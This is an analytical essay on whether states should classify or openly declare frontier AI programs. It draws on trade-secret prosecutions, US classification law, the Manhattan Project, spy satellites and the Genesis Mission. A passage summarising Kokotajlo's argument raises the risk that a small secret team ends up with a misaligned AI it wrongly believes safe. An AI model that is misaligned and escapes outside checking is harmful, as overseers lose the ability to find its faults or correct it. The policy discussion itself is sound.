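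In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he stole thousands of pages. Ding's lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

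In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven of Ding's espionage convictions but upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. His ruling described the theft shown by the trial evidence as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

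On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities in his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*; Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

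Another engineer, Chenguang Gong, was sentenced to 46 months in prison for stealing technology that the US government uses to detect missile launches. He took more than 3,600 files, according to the US Department of Justice. The two engineers' sentences are hard to compare because Gong pleaded guilty and the technology was military, but they show how widely punishments for trade secret theft can vary.

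Ding and Gong both copied files, and copying leaves records. ISL3's clipboard limits and data monitoring seem well suited to stopping a theft like Ding's. A researcher who memorizes a method and describes it to a new employer leaves no such record, and a prosecutor would have to prove both that the conversation took place and that the idea was secret. Court cases are therefore a poor guide to how often methods leak by word of mouth. Much of the movement between developers is also legal. California, where several leading companies are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

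### How long a secret lasts

Rivals may also discover a method for themselves. From 2012 to 2023, the compute that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by half about every eight months, according to an estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. Over a year, that makes the same compute go further by a factor of

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8.

If a program finds a technique that halves the compute needed for training and keeps it secret, a rival that improves at the average rate will still make up that factor of two with other techniques in about eight months. The program should have found more improvements by then, but it can stay ahead only if it keeps producing new secrets.

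The measured period ended in 2023, before reasoning models arrived (these work through a problem step by step before answering) and before AI systems took on a large share of AI research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still use roughly threefold a year as the current rate of progress. If progress is now faster, each secret loses its value sooner.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some methods to give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Nobody seems to have measured how long rivals typically take to rediscover an AI method, so the evidence comes from individual cases. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but did not explain in detail how it had trained the model. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with a paper describing its methods.

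DeepSeek took only four months, but it had public information to start from. OpenAI had said that it used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and anyone could see that OpenAI's new model did better when it reasoned for longer. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. The case is better evidence that rivals can learn where to look from a successful product than that they would have found the method unaided.

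Some older state secrets lasted longer. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised essentially the encryption method now called RSA, and three academics in the United States found it independently in 1977. IBM researchers knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and kept it secret at the US National Security Agency's request. Academics published it around 1990. Few people outside government worked on cryptography in the 1970s, but many thousands now work on AI, so a state should probably expect its AI methods to stay exclusive for a much shorter time.

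### Limits on travel and publication

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. This was reportedly guidance, not a formal ban.

The United States does not seem to have a comparable rule for AI researchers in general. People with security clearances must report private foreign trips in advance, which would apply to much of the staff of a classified program. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States. These rules generally exempt published research, so they do little to stop a scientist from publishing a method.

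Companies have also imposed their own limits. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. If the eight-month halving time is roughly right, this delay protects a useful part of a method's value while still letting the scientists publish.

A sudden stop in publication can also reveal a secret program. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it. A hidden AI program that suddenly stopped well-known researchers from publishing would risk being discovered in the same way. A declared program can tell its scientists to stop publishing without revealing anything new, because its rivals already know it exists.

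Openness about staff is more dangerous for a declared program. Foreign recruiters can use a staff list to decide whom to befriend. A research paper, even one that omits the crucial details, shows which ideas the team considers promising, and its author list shows who understands them. Interviews are especially well suited to elicitation because a scientist who wants to be helpful may explain too much. The ISL4 reviews of publications and social media would reduce these risks, but journalists and outside scientists would have less information.

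Announcing the program need not reveal its algorithmic secrets, because a minister can describe its purpose and budget without knowing any of its methods.

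## What classification adds, and what it costs

Developers can guard their weights and methods without classifying anything. Classification mainly adds legal rules about access and the threat of prison.

### Who may classify information

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets four conditions for classifying information in the US. The official must hold the power to classify, which belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and the people to whom they delegate it in writing. The government must own or control the information, or it must come from work done by or for the government. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, intelligence methods, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. The official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Information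 is Confidential if disclosure would cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave.

Most employees who mark documents follow a classification guide, in which the agency lists the classified facts and the level of each, rather than making these judgments themselves. The guide for a state AI program might put the training methods at Top Secret and the size of the computing cluster at Secret, and leave the budget unclassified. Officials must mark which parts of a document are classified. If only a small part is, they should put it in a separate addendum where feasible, so that more people can read the rest.

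Under Obama's order, officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. This ban is hard to enforce because it depends on motive, which the official who classified the document knows best. Officials also may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security, and they must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. People with access may challenge a classification and appeal to an interagency panel, and agencies must protect them from retribution. Outsiders can request a document's release, but they have to know enough about it to ask for it.

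The ownership condition lets officials classify the work of a government laboratory or of a company under contract to one. A company that trains a model with its own money normally owns it, so to classify the model the government would have to take control of it, bring the work under contract or get a new law from Congress. The government can impose secrecy on private patent applications, but a company that wants to keep a training method secret is unlikely to apply for a patent.

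### Clearance and need-to-know

To see a classified document, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the contents for their work. Applicants for a clearance describe their relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts and drug use. Investigators check the answers and interview people who know the applicant, and officials then decide whether to trust the applicant. Even a Top Secret clearance does not entitle its holder to read every Top Secret document. An engineer who prepares training data would have no right to see another team's training recipe, so the need-to-know rule makes compartmentalization legally binding.

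The nondisclosure agreement lasts for life, and many former employees must submit what they write about their work for review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take what Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had earned from a book he published without that review, even though the government had conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed nothing classified. A private employer would struggle to get the same remedy against an engineer who had revealed none of its secrets.

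### What happens to people who disclose secrets

The main criminal law is the Espionage Act of 1917, which predates the modern classification system and mostly refers to "national defense" information. Willfully giving such information to someone not entitled to it, or willfully keeping it without authorization, carries up to ten years in prison per count. Passing it to a foreign government can bring a life sentence or, in some cases, death.

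Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, discuss the case of Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman whose classified documents spread through Discord chat rooms in 2023. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 15 years. The judge in the case of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, found too little evidence that he meant to help the Chinese government and sentenced him to less than a year. If Ding's files had been classified defense information, prosecutors would probably not have needed to prove that intent. Willfully keeping the files in a personal account could have been a crime in itself.

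The threat of prosecution is the clearest protection that classification would add for algorithmic secrets, but it has limits. A trial can reveal more of the secret, so officials often punish leaks administratively or drop the case, as Mark and Scher note. Prison also frightens employees far more than it does hackers in other countries.

### Secret from the moment of creation

The United States has a stricter system for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946, Restricted Data covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, and the use of that material to generate energy. It stays restricted unless officials declassify it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because nobody has to decide to classify it. The law also covers private research, so a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home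 would have created Restricted Data. Anyone who passes it on with intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life.

Only one court has directly considered whether this is constitutional. In 1979 a magazine called *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and a federal judge in Wisconsin ordered it not to. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the question.

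Mark and Scher believe Congress would need to pass a new statute to create a similar system for AI research, since no agency has authority to classify private AI research. The statute would also have to survive the First Amendment. Courts presume that the government may not stop a publication in advance unless it can show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 the government could point to the known effects of nuclear weapons, but in September 2025 Mark and Scher thought it had no comparable demonstration for AI. The hacking tests that AISI ran in 2026 would give the government's lawyers more evidence, although a simulated break-in falls far short of showing irreparable damage.

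Mark and Scher also expect courts to treat training algorithms and weights differently. The First Amendment probably protects algorithms, because people write them and discuss them with each other, but probably not weights, which only machines can use. The state would therefore find it easier to restrict publication of weights, which guards and isolated networks already protect better than algorithms. Restricting staff in a state program is simpler, because they sign away much of their freedom to publish when they join. The legal difficulty would mainly involve outsiders who discover the same method independently, which is common in AI.

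China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, also has three levels of secrecy and covers science and technology. It adds a looser category of "work secrets," which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. People who leave secret work face temporary limits on new jobs and foreign travel. The law seems to have no close equivalent of the American ban on classifying information to hide official wrongdoing.

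The line between company secrets and state secrets also appears less clear in China. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) cites reports that DeepSeek took passports from some employees because they might know "trade secrets or even state secrets." Local officials reportedly told recruiters to stop approaching the company's staff.

### The case for classifying frontier AI

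In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had recently fired, published an influential series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. One of them, *Lock Down the Labs*, describes a scenario in which China steals the weights of a model that can do AI research by itself, just as such models are about to make progress much faster. China could run thousands of copies at once, which would erase the American lead. The United States would then have to race, with no time to check that its own systems were safe. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety work, but one or two months would leave none.

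He considered protecting algorithmic secrets even more urgent, since developers were already discovering the methods that later models would use. He estimated that keeping those methods from China could be worth as much as 10 to 100 times more computing power.

Aschenbrenner did not believe that companies could protect model weights and algorithmic secrets alone. A security expert told him that even after a crash security program by private companies, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority. Reducing the risk below 10 percent, the expert said, would more or less require a government project. Aschenbrenner argued that only the state could vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison, guard data centers like military bases and draw on the expertise of the National Security Agency (NSA).

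In a later essay, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028, and argued that security alone justified one. He expected a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. He did not think the government had to nationalize the companies, which might work for it much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. By early December 2026 the government had set up the Super Intelligence Force but had not announced such a project.

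Harris and Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists. They argue that companies cannot design against attacks they don't know about, and many of the best ways to attack a data center are classified. Some of the defenses are classified too, including the standards for blocking stray electronic signals. One former military security specialist told Harris and Harris he would not consider AI chips safe from hostile states "unless the NSA or CIA is involved in designing them." They concluded that intelligence agencies must take part from the first stage of the design, because builders cannot add this protection to a finished data center.

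Mark and Scher explain why a state might extend secrecy beyond its own program, though they do not say that classifying AI research should be a priority. They compare AI chips to the material for a bomb and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. Securing the state's laboratory achieves little if a university or company can publish the same method.

This is a serious argument. Companies cannot withstand the most capable states, and only the state can supply the missing protection. If the state can do so only inside the classified world, frontier AI has to move there too. Many people picture the result as a second Manhattan Project, but that would also require showing that the program's existence must be secret.

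### Do companies need the state's help?

For SL5, they almost certainly do. RAND reached roughly that conclusion in 2024, and the people Harris and Harris interviewed agreed. A former Mossad operative told them that even people who understand cybersecurity underestimate how hard SL5 would be. Another expert thought SL4 alone would take 18 months to two years and a "massive investment." Many of these sources are anonymous and make their living in security, so they may overstate the difficulty, but public work on SL5 by people who want companies to succeed supports the same conclusion.

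Companies also have weak incentives to pay for this level of protection. A developer bears only part of the harm when someone steals or tampers with its model, according to Nevo's proposal for a national sprint to SL5, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. A developer that spends heavily on security may also fall behind competitors that do not.

Below SL5, companies can do much more for themselves. Aschenbrenner points to trading firms such as Jane Street, where an employee could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation. These firms have kept their secrets without classifying anything. They are probably not the top target of a foreign intelligence service, so their record is little evidence of what companies could do at SL5, but it shows that private employers can keep valuable ideas from ordinary competitors.

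### Does the help have to be classified?

The argument for classification is weaker here. IFP wants the government to develop tools that companies or agencies could use quickly if a model became important enough to need them. IFP doesn't sort its measures by how secret they would have to be, so the right-hand column below is only an estimate.

| Help that IFP proposes | Who would provide or lead it | Would it need classification? |
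|---|---|---|
| Tools to find and repair weaknesses in AI software | NSA and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA | Mostly not |
| Chips that resist tampering and leak fewer signals | Agencies that license their technology to industry | Partly, because the government has withheld some of it |
| Background checks for AI staff | The federal cybersecurity agency and the Pentagon's vetting agency | No |
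| Data centers built to SL5 | The Defense or Energy Department, with private partners | Some details of their defenses |
| Attack exercises every three months | NSA, Cyber Command and CIA | Yes, for the methods of attack |
| Warnings about foreign spies and hackers | Intelligence agencies | Yes |

On this estimate, most of the information that has to be classified is what the state gives the company. A few security engineers would need clearances to read a warning about a foreign hacking operation, but their colleagues could keep developing an unclassified model. IFP proposes faster clearances for key industry staff for this purpose. Harris and Harris suggest that agencies declassify more of what they know about threats so that companies can act on it.

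The SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them but run them through partnerships, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. Some of these laboratories do both classified and unclassified research, so government ownership would not require all the work to be secret.

The government can also vet people without classifying their work. Staff at commercial nuclear power plants go through background checks, and IFP cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as a precedent for AI. The Atomic Energy Act protects some unclassified information, such as the security plans of nuclear plants, and people who disclose it can face criminal penalties. Congress could write a similar law for weights and training methods, with longer sentences than Ding received under trade secret law. Such a law would provide much of the deterrence Aschenbrenner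 wanted, but agencies and courts would lack the long experience they have with classified information.

### Does a classified program have to be hidden?

None of the writers who argue for classification says the program itself must be hidden. Aschenbrenner compared AI secrets to the blueprints of the B-21 bomber and the Columbia-class submarine, two weapons the US government acknowledges. He also expected Congress to be involved, because the project would cost trillions of dollars.

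Harris and Harris go further, arguing that the United States could not hide a project of this size because adversaries would notice its electricity use. Everyone they asked agreed, including people from the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department. Spreading the computers across several states might make the project harder to see, but intelligence specialists warned that the links between sites would be too easy to attack. China would therefore know about the project from the start. Their report shows how to publish a plan while keeping its most dangerous details secret. They blacked out many passages on methods of attack and changed the length of the gaps so that readers could not guess the missing words.

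In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025) expects that a developer could keep the existence of AGI secret for some months. Many companies run enormous data centers, so a rival that can see one does not know whether the model inside has just become far more capable. A state could use this uncertainty to hide a program inside a company's ordinary business.

The Manhattan Project is the best test of whether hiding a program would stop thieves. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports that the project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and that Los Alamos, the town where scientists designed the bomb, did not appear on any map. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating military spending, asked about the project in 1943, but the secretary of war persuaded him to leave it alone. Truman received a full briefing only after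 he became president in April 1945.

The Soviet Union already knew a great deal by then. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, had fled to Britain from the Nazis. He joined the British bomb project in 1941 and soon began giving its secrets to Soviet intelligence. The Americans accepted Britain's assurance that he was reliable, and in August 1944 he arrived at Los Alamos. The following June he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

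Theodore Hall was 18 when he came to Los Alamos from Harvard. While on leave in New York in the autumn of 1944, he found Soviet contacts and offered them information about the same design. Hall later said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was essentially a copy of the American one.

Hiding the project could not have stopped Fuchs or Hall, because both worked inside it. Hall volunteered, so no foreign recruiter had to find him. Better vetting might have stopped Fuchs, and narrower access would have limited what he could take. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, let its scientists discuss their work across groups because he thought this would help them solve problems faster. These decisions about vetting and access would have mattered just as much in a program that the public knew about.

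Secrecy seems to have worked better against Germany. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor, and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. German physicists made a faulty measurement, rejected graphite and turned to heavy water, which was very hard to get. Aschenbrenner believes this mistake doomed the German bomb. Historians are less sure, because Germany never gave the work the money and industrial priority that a bomb required. Either way, Fermi withheld a single result that no official had classified, two years before the Manhattan Project existed. The episode is therefore good evidence for protecting algorithmic secrets, but little evidence about hiding a program.

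### Fewer people to catch mistakes

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, argues that secret training would be dangerous even if no foreign spy got in. He estimated in 2025 that developers typically had a new capability for three to nine months before they announced it, and expected them to wait longer once AI could do their research. During that time, only a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the latest system could be trusted.

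A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. They would hesitate to consult outside experts, because each new person might leak. Kokotajlo thinks this group will most likely end up with a misaligned system that it believes to be safe. If the system does obey them, they would have more power than any government has had, and hardly anyone outside would know.

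Kokotajlo also explains why whistleblowers might not help. A company that hides its work from the White House risks being shut down if an employee exposes it. If executives have already told the president that secrecy protects the country from China, the president is more likely to see the employee as a traitor. Classification would make this worse because the disclosure would also be a crime.

Kokotajlo would keep the weights secure but publish much of the rest. Developers would report what their best internal systems can do and publish a safety case explaining why they believe a system is safe. They would also let at least 10,000 outside researchers test, under close monitoring, every model they still use internally. Kokotajlo guesses that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking for problems. He also wants company heads to promise not to train AGI in secret. This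 is probably the closest published proposal to a non-secrecy pledge, although it would bind companies, not states. He says he is not confident in these recommendations.

Kokotajlo's argument depends heavily on how much openness would help a rival. He thinks it would help very little, because China will probably learn about the program through spies and hackers anyway. That reasoning is more convincing for the program's existence and general abilities than for its methods. The 10,000 researchers would create a new risk, since each of them could use the model's answers to copy some of its ability.

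Supporters of secrecy have a strong safety argument. Aschenbrenner wants a secure lead so the United States can slow down for safety checks without China overtaking it, and outside reviewers are of little use if a reckless rival has stolen the same model. He also prefers elected governments, with their courts and constitutional limits, to company bosses who answer to almost nobody. But a secure lead only gives the program time to find faults, and a small team is more likely to miss them.

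Harris and Harris worry about concentrated power. They want overseers to talk directly to the technical staff, and they propose whistleblower protections and a duty to report problems. They also want the United States to commit to "as much transparency and oversight as we can," partly to give allies a reason to prefer its project to China's. A classified program could adopt most of these measures by giving the overseers security clearances. That would give the public some protection against abuse, but it could not replace thousands of independent scientists looking for technical errors.

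One reader replied to Kokotajlo that publicity would do less to spread power than he hopes, because whoever chooses the AI's goals has the power, and the government might take control if a company announced what it had built. This is a fair criticism of the idea that openness is enough, but it does not show that secrecy would be safer. The government could take control of a secret program just as easily, and nobody outside would be able to object.

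### Secrecy that spreads to the rules

Officials can use a real need for secrecy to cover their own mistakes. In 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia and killed nine people. Three widows sued the government, and the Air Force refused to produce the accident report, saying that disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court accepted the refusal in 1953 without reading the report. A victim's daughter found the declassified report in 2000. It described poor maintenance and contained little that looked secret. Obama's order now prohibits classifying a document to hide mistakes, but a judge who does not read the document cannot tell whether officials have broken that rule.

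A state AI program would give officials similar opportunities. A failed safety test might reveal a weakness that an enemy could exploit, and it might also embarrass the person who approved the model. An official could honestly cite the weakness as the reason for classifying the result and still be glad that secrecy prevents the embarrassment.

Governments can also keep the rules themselves from the public. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had not released its framework for AI models by mid-October 2026, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described quiet efforts by the NSA to slow AI work that bears on encryption, and compared them to "a secret regulatory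 regime." Officials may have good reasons to hide which codes AI can break, but those reasons do not explain why they should also hide which agency can delay a model, or under what law.

Once officials have classified something, it may stay secret long after the need has passed. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes a backlog of more than 400 million pages of records at least 25 years old that a new center had to work through. If officials cannot choose an earlier date, they normally mark information for declassification after 10 years and may extend this to 25. Ten years is extremely long for an AI method. If the compute needed to reach a given performance keeps halving every eight months, there will be 15 halvings in that time:

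2^(120/8) = 2^15 ≈ 33,000.

A method that seemed vital in the first year would be worthless to almost anyone by the tenth. Officials may choose a much earlier declassification date, and a year or two would probably be enough for most training methods.

### Slower work and harder hiring

Government background checks can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers. By one measure, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, and it might be impossible to clear many of them. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at leading American developers were born abroad. Some have become citizens, but the rest generally cannot get an ordinary clearance. The government can grant them a Limited Access Authorization for particular work, and Harris and Harris want it to do so far more often. They also propose replacing the usual investigation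 with faster private checks, which they believe would also be more thorough.

Researchers who could get a clearance may not want one. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Harris and Harris are more hopeful. They think many researchers see this work as a calling and would put up with a remote site. Both views are probably right about some people, so a program could lose valuable staff even if most stayed.

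The post *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that security good enough to stop states would slow both safety research and work on new capabilities "a lot." Aschenbrenner accepts some delay. He argues that it's better to keep the results of research done at 90 percent of full speed than to work at full speed and have everything stolen. Whether this is right depends on the size of the slowdown. Suppose a program is 12 months ahead of a rival that advances at the program's normal speed. Over two years, a 10 percent slowdown costs the program

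24 months × 0.10 = 2.4 months,

so it is still 9.6 months ahead. A 50 percent slowdown costs 12 months and wipes out the lead, even if the rival never steals anything. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much classification would slow a frontier developer.

Much of the delay would come from isolated networks and strict compartments, which a program aiming for SL5 or ISL5 would need anyway. Classification adds the wait for clearances, the loss of some foreign staff and the review of publications. A program can reduce these burdens by classifying less. Nevo told AI Frontiers that SL5 does not require a whole organization to work in secure rooms, because most staff do not need to read the full weights directly. Aschenbrenner thought probably only dozens of people at any one developer needed to know the key details of a given breakthrough. If both are right, a program could reserve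 the strictest clearances for a few small teams and let most of its researchers work under ordinary company rules.

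## Programs declared in public with their contents closed

The United States publicly acknowledges that it builds stealth bombers, flies spy satellites and keeps several thousand nuclear warheads, but it imprisons people for revealing how these things work. It has run programs this way for decades. Anyone who argues that a state must hide a frontier AI program to protect it therefore has to explain how AI differs from these programs.

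### Acknowledged, unacknowledged and waived programs

The Pentagon puts its most closely guarded work into special access programs, which admit fewer people than an ordinary clearance would. The Federation of American Scientists ranks these programs by sensitivity. Officials may confirm that an acknowledged program exists, but the existence of an unacknowledged program is classified, so they may not mention it in public. A waived program is an unacknowledged one that the secretary of defense has exempted from normal reporting to Congress.

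| Type | What the public may learn | Who in Congress learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | That the program exists, and usually its general purpose | The defense committees |
| Unacknowledged | Nothing | The defense committees |
| Waived | Nothing | Eight senior members of those committees |

Under the U.S. Code, the Pentagon may not start a special access program until it has notified the defense committees and 30 days have passed. These are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of the House and Senate, with their defense subcommittees, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes federal law. The committees also receive a report on special access programs by March 1 each year. The secretary of defense may omit information from this report, case by case, if including it would harm national security, but must still give the omitted information and a justification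 to the chair and ranking minority member of each committee.

The eight members of Congress briefed on a waived Pentagon program always include both Democrats and Republicans, so even a waived AI program would have a few overseers from outside the president's party. They could not warn voters about it, or even most of their colleagues. A non-secrecy pledge therefore allows an acknowledged program but rules out an unacknowledged one, even if it is lawful.

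Special access programs can contain compartments, sub-compartments and projects, each with its own access list. A government could acknowledge a modest AI program and train its most capable model in a compartment unknown to outsiders. A pledge that covered programs but not the parts inside them would be easy to evade.

Officials can also keep too much secret. FAS mentions Timber Wind, a nuclear-powered rocket that the Pentagon developed as an unacknowledged program in the late 1980s. After the project became public, the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had not adequately justified such strict secrecy.

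The Pentagon's *Special Access Program Policy* (DoD, 2024) is public, and it assigns responsibility for overseeing programs whose names officials will not confirm. A state AI program could publish a similar policy without revealing anything about its models.

### What Groves published in August 1945

The Manhattan Project went from secret to publicly declared in less than a week. President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, and on August 12 the War Department published a technical history by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had commissioned the Smyth Report in 1944. He knew that reporters would press his scientists for information as soon as the army used the bomb. With the report in print, the scientists would know they could discuss its contents but nothing else.

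Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worked from written rules. A fact had to help readers understand the project, or be of real scientific interest. It also had to be fairly harmless, which it could be for any of these reasons:

- competent scientists already knew it;
- they could work it out from what they knew, once they learned that the bomb had succeeded;
- it had no real bearing on making bombs;
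- a team of 15 scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

Smyth described nuclear fission, the plutonium reactors at Hanford and several ways of separating the kind of uranium used in bombs. He left out implosion, which means squeezing plutonium with explosives until it detonates, and most of the chemistry and metallurgy. The government kept implosion secret until 1951, when prosecutors needed testimony about it for the trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. Soviet spies had already passed on the design in 1945, so the secrecy had protected little.

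A Soviet publisher issued the report in Russian in early 1946. It gave Soviet engineers an official account of which approaches had worked, so they could worry less about dead ends. The censors also mistakenly let the first printing mention that fission products can "poison" a reactor by absorbing the neutrons it runs on, a problem that had briefly shut down the first Hanford reactor. Princeton University Press omitted the remark from its September 1945 edition. Soviet translators compared the two editions, noticed the omission and could guess that the subject mattered.

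The rule about 15 scientists would suit algorithmic secrets quite well because it is based on how long a secret would last anyway, which in AI is often only months. But officials would have to update it, because a small team with thousands of AI agents can now do far more in a year than a college laboratory could in 1945. They would also have to guess how many such agents a rival has.

### Satellites, warheads and a bomber

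The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) builds and runs American spy satellites. The government classified its existence from its founding in 1961 until September 1992, although newspapers had named it in the early 1970s and Soviet radar could follow its satellites. The Defense Department then admitted that the agency existed, on the recommendation of the director of central intelligence. Officials named its leaders and described its general purpose but kept its budget and its satellites' abilities secret.

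The NRO lost secrets to insiders both before and after that announcement. In 1978 William Kampiles, a former junior CIA employee, sold the Soviet Union the manual for the KH-11 satellite for $3,000. Brian Regan, an Air Force sergeant who had worked at the NRO, tried to sell satellite secrets to Iraq and China and received a life sentence in 2003. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, gave journalists the intelligence agencies' secret budget in 2013, and they published the NRO's share. Three cases are too few to show whether leaks became more or less common after 1992, and the end of the Cold War complicates the comparison. But the Kampiles case does show that keeping the NRO's name secret didn't stop an insider from selling its secrets.

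Admitting that the NRO existed made it easier to hold to account. In 1994 senators complained in public that they had not understood the full cost of its new Virginia headquarters, more than $300 million. Over the next two years investigators found that the agency had built up billions of dollars in unspent money. Congress could have pursued both matters in secret, but voters would not have heard about them.

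In May 2010 the Obama administration announced that the American nuclear stockpile had held 5,113 warheads the previous September, down from a peak of 31,255 in 1967. The total left out several thousand retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Officials did not say how many of each current type there were or where they kept them. Independent analysts had already estimated the total closely, so rivals learned little they could use.

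The Defense and Energy departments must agree before they can declassify the size of the US nuclear stockpile, and successive administrations have disagreed about whether they should. The first Trump administration stopped publishing it. The Biden administration released the missing years' figures in 2021, stopped again, and then gave a figure of 3,748 warheads in July 2024. There is no sign that any of these announcements helped someone steal a weapon or a design. The best-known later leak was about locations, when a 2019 draft report for NATO's parliamentary assembly named six European bases that store American bombs, apparently from published sources. An AI pledge would need a reporting schedule, because a state that may stop reporting whenever it likes can reassure rivals in easy years and withhold information when they most want it.

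The Air Force declared its B-21 bomber early in the program. In October 2015 it announced that Northrop Grumman would build the plane, gave a target price of about $550 million each in 2010 dollars and said it wanted at least 100. The following year it published a drawing and the names of seven major suppliers. It withheld the value of the contract, over the objections of some senators, as well as the plane's range, payload and details of its stealth design. At the unveiling in December 2022, guests saw the plane only from the front. It first flew in November 2023, in view of photographers outside the factory.

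No theft of the B-21's design has become public, but its predecessor, the B-2, had a worse record. Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had worked on the B-2's propulsion system, left Northrop in 1986. Nearly two decades later he helped China design an exhaust nozzle that would make a cruise missile harder to detect, and in 2011 a judge sentenced him to 32 years in prison. Gowadia took valuable knowledge with him in his memory, as an AI researcher could do with a training method.

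In all these cases, the officials who ran the program decided what to disclose, with some pressure from Congress. They announced what rivals could already see or would soon find out, and withheld what a rival would need to copy or defeat the system.

### The Genesis Mission

The United States already has a declared government program to train AI models. On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition." The Energy Department, which runs the program, is to combine its supercomputers, commercial cloud services and the government's scientific data in a single platform. It is to use the platform to train scientific foundation models, which are large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks, and is also to build AI agents that test hypotheses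 and automate research. The order set a target of a first demonstration within 270 days, by August 2026.

The public therefore knows who is in charge of the Genesis Mission, what it is for and roughly when each part is due. It may not count as a frontier program, because the order doesn't require its models to match those of the leading companies. But it's the closest match to the announcement in the opening example, and its security clauses show how a government words such requirements.

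The order requires the energy secretary to run the platform in line with classification rules, supply chain security and federal cybersecurity standards. For work with outsiders, the secretary must write standard agreements for sharing data and models, and clear policies on who owns inventions and how to protect trade secrets. Outside researchers must comply with "uniform and stringent" rules on access to data, models and computers, including export controls, and pass vetting to the highest standards. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, notes in a commentary that the order relies on these general requirements without citing any particular regulation.

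The order is vague about the assets that matter most. It does not name model weights, and "best practices" could mean anything from SL2 to SL5. This vagueness may be sensible in a public document, since the details belong in a classification guide and in contracts, but outsiders cannot tell whether those details are any good.

The order also sets few rules for the models. It names no one who can halt a training run and requires no safety tests. The secretary must report to the president each year on the platform's abilities, users and results, but nobody has to publish the report. A declared program can therefore meet every security requirement in the order without giving the public enough information to judge whether its AI is safe.

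### A framework whose rules are secret

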